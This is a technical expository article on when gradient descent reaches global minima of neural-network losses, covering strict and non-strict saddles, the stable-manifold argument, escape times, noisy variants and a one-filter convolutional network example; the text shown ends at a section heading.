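# Global convergence of gradient descent on neural-network losses with non-differentiable points or degenerate saddles

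## Gradient descent, critical points and kinds of saddle

Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. It starts from a setting of the network's weights, usually random, and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. As a function of the weights, the error usually has many valleys, flat stretches and passes between valleys, so the method may end somewhere other than the lowest point. Global convergence means that it reaches the lowest point from a stated set of starting positions. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves the best-known theorem in the area, which rules out ending at a saddle point for almost all starts. The theorem assumes a smoother error function than many small networks have, and since 2017 several groups have looked for proofs with weaker assumptions.

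### The loss as a function of the weights

A network turns an input x into an output Φ(x, w), where w is a list of n real numbers, the weights. Given m data points x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, the *empirical loss* is the average error on that sample, here with squared error:

L(w) = (1/m) Σⱼ (Φ(xⱼ, w) − yⱼ)².

The data stay fixed during training, so L is a function of the weights alone, defined on n-dimensional space. The *population loss* replaces the average over a sample with the expectation over the input distribution. Theorists often prefer it because it has a closed form for Gaussian inputs and simple networks.

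Many networks use the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so it has a kink there and no derivative. The smallest ReLU network has one weight and the output max(0, wx). With the single data point x = 1, y = 1, its empirical loss is (max(0, w) − 1)². This is constant at 1 for w < 0 and equals the parabola (w − 1)² for w > 0, with its minimum at w = 1. The loss has a kink at w = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to −2.

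Suppose instead that x follows the standard normal distribution and the label is max(0, x). The population loss is (w − 1)²/2 for w > 0 and (w² + 1)/2 for w < 0. Averaging removes the flat stretch, but the kink at w = 0 remains, now with slope 0 on the left and −1 on the right.

This last example is a *teacher–student setting*, in which a fixed network, the teacher, supplies the labels, and training adjusts a second network, the student, to match it. *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2017) uses this setting with a small convolutional network. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is max(0, ⟨v₁, x⟩) + max(0, ⟨v₂, x⟩) for two fixed unit vectors v₁ and v₂, and the student has the same form with trainable vectors w₁ and w₂. The setting is useful because a student of the same form as the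 teacher has zero loss when its weights equal the teacher's, so the target of training is known in advance.

### Gradient descent, gradient flow and convexity

The *gradient* ∇L(w) is the vector of the n partial derivatives of L. For a small displacement v,

L(w + v) = L(w) + ⟨∇L(w), v⟩ + O(‖v‖²),

so the steepest way down is along −∇L(w). Gradient descent repeats the step w ↦ G(w), where

G(w) = w − η∇L(w)

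is the *gradient descent map* and η > 0 is the step size. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the effect of one step: the loss changes by −η‖∇L(w)‖² plus a term of order η². A small enough step therefore lowers the loss wherever the gradient is not zero. Practical training mostly estimates the gradient from a random part of the data (stochastic gradient descent), whereas the theorems of Lee and colleagues and of Brutzkus and Globerson concern the exact gradient.

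*Gradient flow* is the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Along it, the loss falls at exactly the rate ‖∇L(w)‖², with no risk of overshooting. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the flow as an idealisation of gradient descent with small steps. A theorem about the flow does not necessarily hold for gradient descent because, as Zhao adds, discrete-time results need extra conditions on the step size.

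Classical guarantees for gradient descent assume that the loss is *convex*, meaning that L(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λL(u) + (1 − λ)L(v) for all u, v and all λ between 0 and 1. A differentiable convex function lies above each of its tangents:

L(v) ≥ L(w) + ⟨∇L(w), v − w⟩ for all v.

If ∇L(w) = 0, the right-hand side is L(w), so no point has a lower loss. Network losses are generally not convex. In the one-weight example with a single data point, L(−1) = 1 and L(1) = 0, so convexity would require L(0) ≤ 1/2, but L(0) = 1.

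### Critical points and the Hessian

A *global minimum* is a point where L takes its lowest value, and a *local minimum* is a point where L takes its lowest value within some neighbourhood of that point. A *critical point* is a point where L is differentiable and ∇L = 0. Critical points are exactly the points that G leaves in place. A *stationary point*, a wider term for losses with kinks, is either a critical point or a non-differentiable point that meets some stated substitute for ∇L = 0. Several substitutes are in use, and they do not always give the same stationary points. Many authors treat "critical" and "stationary" as synonyms.

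The *Hessian* ∇²L(w) is the n × n matrix of second partial derivatives. Near a critical point w,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀ∇²L(w)v,

so the loss curves upwards along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative ones. Castera (2021), in *Inertial Newton Algorithms Avoiding Strict Saddle Points*, recalls the standard tests. At a local minimum no eigenvalue is negative. Conversely, a critical point whose eigenvalues are all positive is a local minimum. The tests leave a gap where the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. *Mathematical Analysis Volume II* (2023) illustrates it with x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴. Both have the Hessian diag(2, 0) at the origin, which is a minimum of x² + y⁴ and not of x² − y⁴.

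A *saddle point* is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. It is *strict* if the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue and *non-strict* if it has none. The usual example of a strict saddle, as in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), is x² − y² at the origin, where the Hessian is diag(2, −2) and the function decreases in both directions along the y-axis. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) gives a non-strict example, x² + y³, whose Hessian at the origin is diag(2, 0). This function decreases towards negative y, but only at third order, so the second derivatives at the origin do not show it.

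Lee and colleagues define a strict saddle as any critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so their definition also includes many local maxima. This is harmless for their purpose because a minimisation method should avoid both saddles and maxima.

### Two meanings of "degenerate"

In geometry, a critical point is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026) use the word this way in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* and note that every non-strict saddle is degenerate. The Hessian at a non-strict saddle has no negative eigenvalue, and if all its eigenvalues were positive, the point would be a local minimum, so at least one is zero.

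The converse fails because a strict saddle can be degenerate. As a function of x, y and z, x² − y² has Hessian diag(2, −2, 0) at the origin, so the origin is both a strict saddle and degenerate. Such points also occur in neural-network losses. In the two-neuron problem of Li and colleagues, suppose the angle between v₁ and v₂ is at most 90°, and let v̄ be the unit vector halfway between them. Every pair w₁ = s₁v̄, w₂ = s₂v̄ with s₁, s₂ > 0 and s₁ + s₂ = r is a saddle, where r depends only on the angle and is about 1.51 when v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular. These saddles form a line segment along which the gradient is zero, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Li and colleagues prove that the Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue at each of these saddles.

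Brutzkus and Globerson use "degenerate" more narrowly, for a saddle whose Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue and no negative ones, which makes it a non-strict saddle. The difference matters because the theorem of Lee and colleagues still applies when some eigenvalues are zero, as long as at least one is negative. From here on, "non-strict" refers to Brutzkus and Globerson's narrower sense, and "degenerate" keeps its geometric meaning. Castera uses "non-strict saddle" more broadly, for any critical point with a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones, even a minimum.

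| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Kind of point | Degenerate in geometry | Degenerate for Brutzkus and Globerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | 2, −2 | strict saddle | no | no |
| x² − y² in x, y, z | 2, −2, 0 | strict saddle | yes | no |
| x² + y³ | 2, 0 | non-strict saddle | yes | yes |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | minimum | yes | no, since it is not a saddle |

### Lipschitz gradients

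How long a step is safe depends on how fast the gradient changes. A function has a (globally) *Lipschitz gradient* if a single constant ℓ satisfies

‖∇L(u) − ∇L(v)‖ ≤ ℓ‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

For twice-differentiable functions, this is equivalent to every eigenvalue of the Hessian lying between −ℓ and ℓ at every point. The function f(x) = x² has derivative 2x, and |2u − 2v| = 2|u − v|, so ℓ = 2 works everywhere. The function f(x) = x⁴ has derivative 4x³, which changes by 4|u|³ between 0 and u. Dividing by the distance |u| gives a ratio of 4u², which exceeds any constant when |u| is large enough. On a bounded interval [−R, R], the constant 12R² works, so the gradient of x⁴ is only *locally* Lipschitz.

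With a global constant ℓ, a step of gradient descent satisfies

L(G(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²,

and any η below 2/ℓ lowers the loss from every starting point with a non-zero gradient. No fixed step size does this for x⁴. One step takes x to x(1 − 4ηx²), which is further from zero than x whenever |x| > 1/√(2η). With η = 0.01 the threshold is about 7.07: a start at 7 moves to −6.72 and goes on to approach the minimum, while a start at 8 moves to −12.48, then to about 65, and diverges.

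When training adjusts two layers at once, the output contains products of weights, so the squared loss has fourth-degree terms. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² for two weights a and b grows like t⁴ along the line a = b = t. Achour and colleagues note that the squared loss of an N-layer network with no activation function is a polynomial of degree 2N.

### Measure zero and random starts

A set has (Lebesgue) *measure zero* if, for every ε > 0, countably many boxes with total volume below ε can cover it. In the plane, a unit segment of the x-axis has measure zero because a rectangle of width 1 and arbitrarily small height covers it. Any countable union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero, so the whole x-axis does too, since it consists of countably many unit segments. Any curve of finite length in the plane also has measure zero.

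If the starting point is drawn from a probability density p, such as a Gaussian or uniform density, it lands in a set S with probability equal to the integral of p over S. This integral is zero if S has measure zero. A statement that holds for *almost every initialisation* can fail only on a set of measure zero, so it holds with probability one for any starting point drawn from a density.

On x² − y², gradient descent with step size η sends (x, y) to ((1 − 2η)x, (1 + 2η)y). For η < 1/2, it converges to the saddle from every start on the x-axis and from no other start. A random start misses the axis with probability 1 but may land close to it, so a guarantee that holds for almost every start does not bound the time needed to escape the saddle. For example, with η = 0.1, iterates that start at y = 10⁻⁶ take 76 steps to reach y = 1.

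Exceptional sets also contain starting points that someone might choose on purpose. For example, if the two student neurons studied by Li and colleagues start with identical non-zero weights, symmetry gives them identical gradients. Gradient flow therefore keeps them identical, so they can never match two different teacher neurons.

Even if a bad set has measure zero, gradient descent may reach it from many starting points. For f(x) = x² and η = 1/2, the gradient descent map sends every x to 0, so the preimage of that single point is the whole line. A map is *non-singular* if the preimage of every measure-zero set has measure zero, and proofs that gradient descent avoids saddles must ensure that G has this property.

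### Three claims about where training ends

Writers on optimisation use "gradient descent converges" for three different claims.

The weakest form of convergence is that the gradient tends to zero. This follows from the inequality for a single step whenever L has a Lipschitz gradient, η < 2/ℓ, and L is bounded below, as every squared loss is. Summing the inequality over all steps shows that the squared gradient norms have a finite sum, so the norms tend to zero. The weights may still not converge. On eʷ, which has no minimum, gradient flow moves towards −∞ while the gradient vanishes. On the smooth "Mexican hat" functions that *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024) cites, a gradient-flow path circles forever and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle. Bounded paths of analytic functions (those equal to their own power series near each point) do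 converge to a single critical point. If the gradient has no global Lipschitz constant, the loss can tend to infinity even while the gradient tends to zero. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (2022) gives a function, bounded below, on which this happens under gradient descent with shrinking steps.

A stronger claim is that the iterates converge to a local minimum. Proving it requires showing that the iterates have a limit and that this limit is not a saddle. Lee and colleagues rule out convergence to strict saddles for almost every initialisation and treat the existence of a limit as a separate question. Non-strict saddles are an obstacle because gradient flow on x² + y³, for example, converges to the saddle at the origin from every starting point with y > 0.

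Convergence to a global minimum is the strongest of the three claims, and avoiding saddles does not guarantee it. In the one-weight ReLU example with a single data point, every w < 0 is a local minimum with loss 1, while the global minimum has loss 0. Gradient descent started at a negative w never moves, because the gradient there is zero. The two weaker claims hold, but under a symmetric random initialization, gradient descent gets stuck this way half the time.

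One way to close the gap is to prove that every local minimum is global. Ma does so for the best rank-one approximation of a symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues, where the loss is ½‖M − xxᵀ‖² (half the sum of squared entries). Its non-zero critical points are eigenvectors of M, scaled so that ‖x‖² equals the eigenvalue λ. If λ is smaller than the largest eigenvalue λ₁, the second derivative along a unit top eigenvector is 2(λ − λ₁), which is negative, so only top eigenvectors can be local minima. Ma warns that "all local minima are global" is not enough without a strict-saddle condition, because some functions with the first property still cannot be optimised efficiently. Li and colleagues prove that their two-neuron loss has no bad local minimum as long as both student weights are non-zero, but they still need a separate analysis of the training path.

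Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, even for polynomials of degree four, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all such functions unless P = NP. A proof of global convergence therefore has to use specific properties of the network, the data or the starting distribution.

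## The standard theorem on avoiding saddles and what it assumes

The theorem of Lee and colleagues applies to a loss L on n-dimensional space with continuous second derivatives and a gradient that is Lipschitz everywhere with one constant ℓ. Let w* be a strict saddle, let the step size satisfy 0 < η < 1/ℓ, and draw the starting point w₀ from any distribution that has a density. If wₖ denotes the weights after k steps, then

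Pr(wₖ → w* as k → ∞) = 0.

The starting points from which gradient descent converges to w* form a set of measure zero. The proof first shows that all such points near the saddle lie on a surface of lower dimension. It then takes repeated preimages of that surface under the gradient descent map G to cover starting points that are far away.

### Near the saddle

Let H be the Hessian at w* and I the identity matrix. For a small displacement v,

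G(w* + v) ≈ w* + (I − ηH)v.

If v is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, one step multiplies a displacement along v by 1 − ημ. The Lipschitz bound gives |μ| ≤ ℓ, so this multiplier is positive when η < 1/ℓ. If μ > 0, the multiplier is below 1 and the displacement shrinks. If μ = −λ with λ > 0, the multiplier is 1 + ηλ and the displacement grows geometrically. If μ = 0, the multiplier is exactly 1 and the displacement doesn't change.

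For a quadratic loss the approximation is exact, and gradient descent converges to the saddle only from the flat subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. For other losses, higher-order terms bend this set, but the *stable manifold theorem*, a classical result on dynamical systems, shows that bending does not raise its dimension. Lee and colleagues use a version that gives a neighbourhood B of w* and a smooth surface W through w* such that any sequence of iterates that stays in B forever lies in W. The dimension of W is the number of multipliers that are at most 1, or equivalently the number of non-negative eigenvalues of H. A strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, so W has dimension at most n − 1 and therefore measure zero.

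W can be larger than the set of starting points that converge to the saddle. In directions where H has a zero eigenvalue, the linear approximation does not determine whether nearby iterates approach the saddle, but the theorem includes these directions in W anyway. The proof only requires that W contain all the convergent starting points and have measure zero, so degenerate strict saddles cause no difficulty.

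### From the neighbourhood to the whole space

If the iterates from w₀ converge to w*, they stay in B from some step T onwards, so w_T lies in W. The start w₀ then belongs to G⁻ᵀ(W), the set of points that T steps carry into W. Since T can be any whole number, all convergent starts lie in the countable union

W ∪ G⁻¹(W) ∪ G⁻²(W) ∪ …

This union has measure zero if G is non-singular, and here the proof uses the bound on the step size. For any two points u and v,

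‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≥ ‖u − v‖ − η‖∇L(u) − ∇L(v)‖ ≥ (1 − ηℓ)‖u − v‖.

With η < 1/ℓ the right-hand side is positive unless u = v, so G never sends two different points to the same point. G also reaches every point. To find the point that G sends to a given y, Lee and colleagues minimise ½‖w − y‖² − ηL(w) over w. This function is strongly convex (the eigenvalues of its Hessian all exceed a positive constant), so it has exactly one minimiser, and setting its gradient to zero gives w − η∇L(w) = y.

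G is therefore invertible, and its inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ηℓ). If balls of total volume ε cover W, their preimages fit into balls of total volume ε/(1 − ηℓ)ⁿ. Because W has measure zero, ε can be arbitrarily small, so G⁻¹(W) also has measure zero. The same argument applies to G⁻²(W) and all later preimages.

In *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) extended this argument beyond gradient descent. They consider iterating any continuously differentiable map whose matrix of first derivatives is invertible at every point. They prove that almost no starting point leads to convergence to a fixed point where that matrix has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1. The result also covers coordinate descent and mirror descent, among other methods.

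### Saddles that form lines

The theorem deals with one saddle at a time. It extends to countably many strict saddles, and therefore to any set of isolated ones. The same argument doesn't cover a line of saddles, because a line has uncountably many points and an uncountable union of measure-zero sets can fill the whole space. Such lines occur in network losses, as in the two-neuron problem of Li and colleagues. Lee and colleagues left the case of uncountably many saddles open in 2016.

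Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions*, closed the gap within months. The stable manifold theorem gives each saddle its own neighbourhood B. By Lindelöf's lemma, countably many of these neighbourhoods cover all the saddles. Iterates that converge to any strict saddle eventually stay inside one of the chosen neighbourhoods, and so they lie in its surface W. This holds even if they converge to a saddle other than the one at the centre, because the stable manifold theorem covers every sequence that remains in B. The exceptional set is therefore again a countable union of preimages of surfaces.

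Their example is f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, whose critical points are the line (1/2, s, 1 − s) for all real s. The Hessian is constant, with eigenvalues 2√2, 0 and −2√2, so every point on the line is a strict saddle. With a small step size, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a given saddle form a line. Together these lines fill the plane y + z = 1 + √2(x − 1/2), which has measure zero in three dimensions.

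Panageas and Piliouras also weakened the Lipschitz condition. They require only that the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between −ℓ and ℓ on an open convex region S, that η < 1/ℓ, and that S is *forward-invariant*, meaning that G maps S into itself. The conclusion then holds for almost every starting point in S.

### A worked example

Both 2016 papers use the function

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2.

Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), so the critical points are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diag(1, 3y² − 1). At the origin this is diag(1, −1), a strict saddle. At (0, ±1) it is diag(1, 2), and both points are global minima with value −1/4.

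The entry 3y² − 1 has no upper bound, so the gradient is not globally Lipschitz and the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not apply to their own illustration, as Panageas and Piliouras point out. On the region −1 < x < 1, −2 < y < 2, however, the Hessian's eigenvalues never exceed 11 in size. With η = 1/12, one step is

G(x, y) = (11x/12, (13y − y³)/12).

The second component increases with y on this region and stays between −1.5 and 1.5, so the region is forward-invariant. Iterates that start with y = 0 keep y = 0 and converge to the saddle. Iterates that start at (0.5, 0.01), just off that line, behave as follows.

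| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.209 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.239 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.486 |
| 60 | 0.003 | 0.790 |
| 80 | 0.000 | 0.992 |

The iterates first approach the saddle, coming within 0.092 of it at step 24, and then move away towards the minimum at (0, 1). While y is small, it grows by a factor of about 13/12 per step, so starting ten times closer to the line y = 0 adds about 29 steps.

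On the whole plane, the starts that lead to the saddle form a countable family of horizontal lines. Lee and colleagues describe the line y = 0 as the complete set, which is true only inside the region. Since 13y − y³ is also zero at y = ±√13 ≈ ±3.61, one step takes every point on those two lines to y = 0, and further lines map onto these. The full set still has measure zero, but a proof has to examine such preimages as well as the neighbourhood of the saddle.

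### The five premises

To conclude that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every start, one needs five premises.

1. The loss is twice continuously differentiable.
2. Its gradient is globally Lipschitz, and the step size is below 1/ℓ.
3. Every saddle is strict.
4. The iterates converge.
5. Every local minimum is global.

**Smoothness (1).** The linear approximation I − ηH uses the second derivatives, and their continuity makes G continuously differentiable, as the stable manifold theorem requires. If the Hessian does not exist at a critical point, gradient descent can converge to that point from a set of positive measure, even when the function decreases quadratically in some direction there. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) cites functions with a continuous gradient for which this happens.

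**Lipschitz gradient and small step (2).** The proof uses this premise to make G non-singular. Musat and Boumal show what can happen with a larger step by building a smooth function on the plane that equals (x² − y²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin and (x² + y²)/2 beyond distance 2. Beyond distance 2 the gradient is (x, y), so one step with η = 1 takes every point in that region exactly to the origin, which is a strict saddle. The gradient is globally Lipschitz, but ℓ is at least 1, so η = 1 violates the step-size condition. The example requires the step size to match the curvature exactly, and Musat and Boumal prove that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every step size, even without a Lipschitz bound.

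Gradient descent can also avoid the minima if the step size is too large. At a minimum where the Hessian has an eigenvalue μ, the multiplier 1 − ημ is below −1 when η > 2/μ, and nearby iterates overshoot by more each time. In the worked example, this happens at both minima when η > 1.

**Strict saddles (3).** At a strict saddle, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which supplies the multiplier above 1 and so brings the dimension of W below n. Without it, W can have full dimension, and the argument no longer rules out convergence to the saddle. For example, gradient descent on x² + y³ converges to the saddle from a whole region of starting points. Lee and colleagues add that some such condition is unavoidable in the worst case. Deciding whether the origin is a local minimum of a quartic Σ qᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ², whose Hessian there is zero, is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method would imply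 P = NP.

**Convergence (4).** The theorem holds trivially if the iterates have no limit. Musat and Boumal note that iterates could in principle return to a saddle repeatedly without converging to it, and the theorem does not exclude this. Lee and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee a limit when the step is small. One is that the critical points are isolated and every set {w : L(w) ≤ c} is closed and bounded. The loss (ab − 1)² fails both parts of this condition because its minima form the unbounded curve ab = 1.

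The other condition is that the iterates stay bounded and the loss satisfies the *Łojasiewicz inequality* near each critical point w*:

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ m|L(w) − L(w*)|ᵃ for some m > 0 and 0 ≤ a < 1.

All analytic functions satisfy this inequality. It prevents the gradient from becoming small while the loss is still far above its limit, so the path has finite length and converges to a point. If the exponent a satisfies 0 < a ≤ 1/2, the distance to that point shrinks geometrically. For larger a, the bound on the distance after k steps is of order k^(−(1−a)/(2a−1)).

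**No bad local minima (5).** Premises 1 to 4 already imply that gradient descent reaches a local minimum from almost every start. Premise 5 is used only to conclude that this minimum is global. If we add 0.1y to the function in the worked example, the minima move to y ≈ 0.946 and y ≈ −1.047, with values of about −0.153 and −0.352, and the saddle moves to y ≈ 0.101. Gradient descent still avoids the saddle from almost every start, but about 47% of the starts in the region lead to the worse minimum, at y ≈ 0.946.

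*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists problems for which other researchers have proved premises 3 and 5, including phase retrieval, matrix completion and a form of tensor decomposition. Most of these are not neural-network problems.

### How long an escape can take

Du and colleagues show that the number of steps needed to get past strict saddles can grow exponentially with the dimension, even from an ordinary random start.

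Their construction makes gradient descent pass one saddle after another. Suppose the loss near the first saddle is −γx² + βy² with β > γ > 0. Each step multiplies x by 1 + 2ηγ and y by 1 − 2ηβ. If gradient descent needs t steps to leave along x, those steps multiply y by (1 − 2ηβ)ᵗ. At the next saddle, y is the escape direction, and it grows by a factor of only 1 + 2ηγ per step. Undoing the earlier shrinkage takes at least (β/γ)t steps, so the total time to pass both saddles is at least (1 + β/γ)t. Every further saddle multiplies the time by at least the same factor.

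Du and colleagues join d such saddles with smooth connecting pieces and mirror the resulting function in every coordinate, so that it covers all starting points in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. With their constants, β = e and γ = 1, the factor is about 3.7. Gradient descent still has not passed the last saddle after 3.7ᵈ⁻¹ steps, or about 136,000 steps for d = 10 and about 70 billion for d = 20. The function is bounded, and the Lipschitz constants of its gradient and Hessian grow only polynomially in d, so extreme steepness does not cause the delay. In simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, the time spent at successive saddles grew at the predicted rate.

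This is a worst-case result. The minima lie outside the cube of starting points, and Du and colleagues expect the delay to persist when the minima lie inside it but have not shown this. They also point out that gradient descent is provably fast on some structured problems, such as computing matrix square roots. However, exponential escape time does not require high dimension. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of two variables for which escape takes exponential time with a fairly ordinary initialisation.

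### Adding noise

The delay arises because the iterates come extremely close to the surface W. Random noise in each step pushes them off it again. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, had already used this idea to bound the escape time, a year before the theorem on plain gradient descent. Their *noisy gradient descent* replaces w by

w − η(g + ξ),

where g is a random estimate of the gradient that is correct on average and ξ is a random vector of length 1 with uniform direction.

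They need a quantitative form of strictness. At every point, either the gradient has at least a fixed size, or the Hessian has an eigenvalue below a fixed negative number, or the point is close to a local minimum around which the loss is strongly convex. They also assume that the loss is bounded and that its gradient and Hessian are Lipschitz. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the method then comes within a distance of order √η of a local minimum after on the order of η⁻² log(1/ζ) steps. These bounds omit logarithmic factors in η and polynomial factors in the dimension and the other constants.

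The proof tracks the expected loss. Where the gradient is large, one step lowers it by an amount of order η². Near a saddle, the noise almost always has some component along the direction of negative curvature, which the multiplier 1 + ηλ then amplifies. The expected loss therefore falls by order η within about 1/η steps. A bounded loss cannot keep falling at this rate for more than about η⁻² steps, so by then the iterates have probably come near a local minimum, where they stay with high probability.

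Strong convexity around each minimum is a restrictive assumption for networks because it excludes connected curves of minima, such as ab = 1 for the loss (ab − 1)². Similar curves appear whenever scaling one layer up and the next one down leaves the output unchanged.

Du and colleagues compare plain gradient descent with a later variant by Jin and colleagues, which adds noise only when the gradient is small and no noise has been added recently. If the other constants stay fixed, the bound on the number of steps the variant needs grows only as a power of log d, where d is the dimension. On the function with d saddles, the variant gets close to a local minimum in polynomial time with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ.

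In Ge and colleagues' result, the failure probability ζ cannot be zero with a fixed step size η, because the largest permitted η shrinks to zero with ζ. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2020) removes this limitation by letting the step size decrease during training. Stochastic gradient descent then has zero probability of converging to a given connected set of strict saddles, whatever its starting point. The start need not be random because the noise supplies the randomness. The result requires the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian to stay away from zero along the set, and the noise to be bounded and to have a component in every direction.

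The theorem also assumes a bounded gradient. Liu and Yuan (2023), in *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods without the Bounded Gradient Assumption*, call this assumption very strong because even quadratic functions violate it. They assume instead that the noisy gradient is bounded within each bounded region, and they extend the result to two momentum methods, which carry over part of the previous step. They still assume a globally Lipschitz gradient.

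The noise condition is the hardest to meet in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues observe that sampling data points often produces too little noise in some directions. In a teacher–student setting, the noise disappears at the teacher's weights, where the error on every data point is zero. This is harmless at a global minimum, but these theorems would not cover a saddle where the noise vanishes in the escape direction.

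*Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) studies a method that updates one randomly chosen weight at a time and adds no other noise. For almost every combination of starting point and random choices, the method does not converge to a strict saddle. The proof requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at a strict saddle to be non-zero, which excludes the lines of saddles that Panageas and Piliouras handled for plain gradient descent.

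## A one-filter convolutional network that breaks three of the assumptions

Brutzkus and Globerson analyse a network small enough that its population loss has a short formula. The loss violates three of the five premises. It has a kink at the origin, so it is not twice continuously differentiable (premise 1) and its gradient is not globally Lipschitz (premise 2). Its only saddle is non-strict (premise 3). Gradient descent from a random start still reaches the global minimum with probability close to 1. The proof tracks the angle between the weights and their target instead of using the stable manifold theorem.

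### The network and its population loss

A convolutional network applies one short list of weights, a *filter*, to many parts of its input. Here the input x has d = km entries, which form k non-overlapping patches x[1], …, x[k] of length m. The filter w has m entries, and the network averages its ReLU responses to the patches:

f(x; w) = (1/k) Σᵢ max(0, w·x[i]).

For example, with m = 2 and w = (−1, 1), the network measures how much the input rises on average from the first to the second entry of each patch.

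The labels come from a teacher of the same form with filter w*, and the entries of x are independent standard normal variables. The population loss is ℓ(w) = E[(f(x; w) − f(x; w*))²]. Expanding the square leaves expectations of products of two ReLU outputs, and for Gaussian inputs these have a closed form. If θ is the angle between u and v, then

g(u, v) = E[max(0, u·x) max(0, v·x)] = (1/2π)‖u‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

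This equals ‖u‖‖v‖/2 when u and v point the same way and ‖u‖‖v‖/(2π) when they are perpendicular. It is zero when they point in opposite directions, because the two ReLUs are then never both positive.

Applying w to patch i amounts to multiplying the whole input by a vector that contains w in the positions of that patch and zeros elsewhere. The vectors for two different patches are at right angles because the patches do not overlap. Of the k² pairs of patches, k pair a patch with itself and k² − k pair different patches, so

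E[f(x; w)²] = (1/k²)[k‖w‖²/2 + (k² − k)‖w‖²/(2π)],

E[f(x; w) f(x; w*)] = (1/k²)[k g(w, w*) + (k² − k)‖w‖‖w*‖/(2π)].

With β = (k² − k)/(2π) and γ = β + k/2, the loss becomes

ℓ(w) = (1/k²)[γ‖w‖² − 2β‖w‖‖w*‖ − 2k g(w, w*) + γ‖w*‖²].

It depends on w only through its length and its angle to w*. From here on, let ‖w*‖ = 1, let r be the length of w, and let φ = π − θ be the angle between w and −w*. Then

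ℓ = (1/k²)[γr² − 2βr + γ − (kr/π)(sin φ − φ cos φ)].

### Three special points

When k and m are both at least 2, the loss has a local maximum at the origin, a global minimum at w*, and one saddle on the opposite side of the origin from w*.

**The origin.** In any fixed direction, the loss is quadratic in r with linear coefficient −b/k², where b = 2β + (k/π)(sin φ − φ cos φ). Since b ≥ 2β > 0, the loss falls in every direction from the origin. For k = 2, the initial slope ranges from −0.159 towards −w* to −0.659 towards w*. A differentiable function that falls in one direction rises in the opposite one, so the loss has a kink at the origin. Brutzkus and Globerson count the origin as a critical point even though the loss has no gradient there.

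**The other two points.** Everywhere else the loss is differentiable, with gradient

∇ℓ(w) = A w − (φ/(πk)) w*, where A = (1/k²)[2γ − (2β + (k/π) sin φ)/r].

If w and w* are not parallel, this can vanish only if φ = 0, but φ = 0 would make them parallel. Every critical point therefore lies on the line through w*. On the same side as w*, the only solution is w = w*. On the opposite side φ = 0, so A must be zero, which gives r = β/γ. The second critical point is therefore

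w = −((k² − k)/(k² + (π − 1)k)) w*,

and the fraction simplifies to (k − 1)/(k − 1 + π). For a fixed direction opposite w*, this point minimises the loss over r, but turning the filter towards w* lowers the loss, so it is a saddle.

| Patches k | Position of the saddle | Loss at the saddle | Loss at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2415 w* | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| 10 | −0.741 w* | 0.087 | 0.193 |
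| 100 | −0.969 w* | 0.010 | 0.163 |

With many patches (large k), the saddle lies close to −w* and has a small loss, because the opposite filters w* and −w* produce almost the same output. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x; w*) − f(x; −w*) is the average of w*·x[i] over the patches, and the expected square of that average is 1/k.

Both conditions on k and m matter. If k = 1, the saddle merges with the origin, the origin is no longer a local maximum, and w* is the only critical point. The earlier one-weight example with a normally distributed input is the case k = m = 1. If m = 1 and k ≥ 2, the filter is a single number and cannot rotate, so the point opposite w* is a local minimum with positive loss.

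### Why the saddle is non-strict

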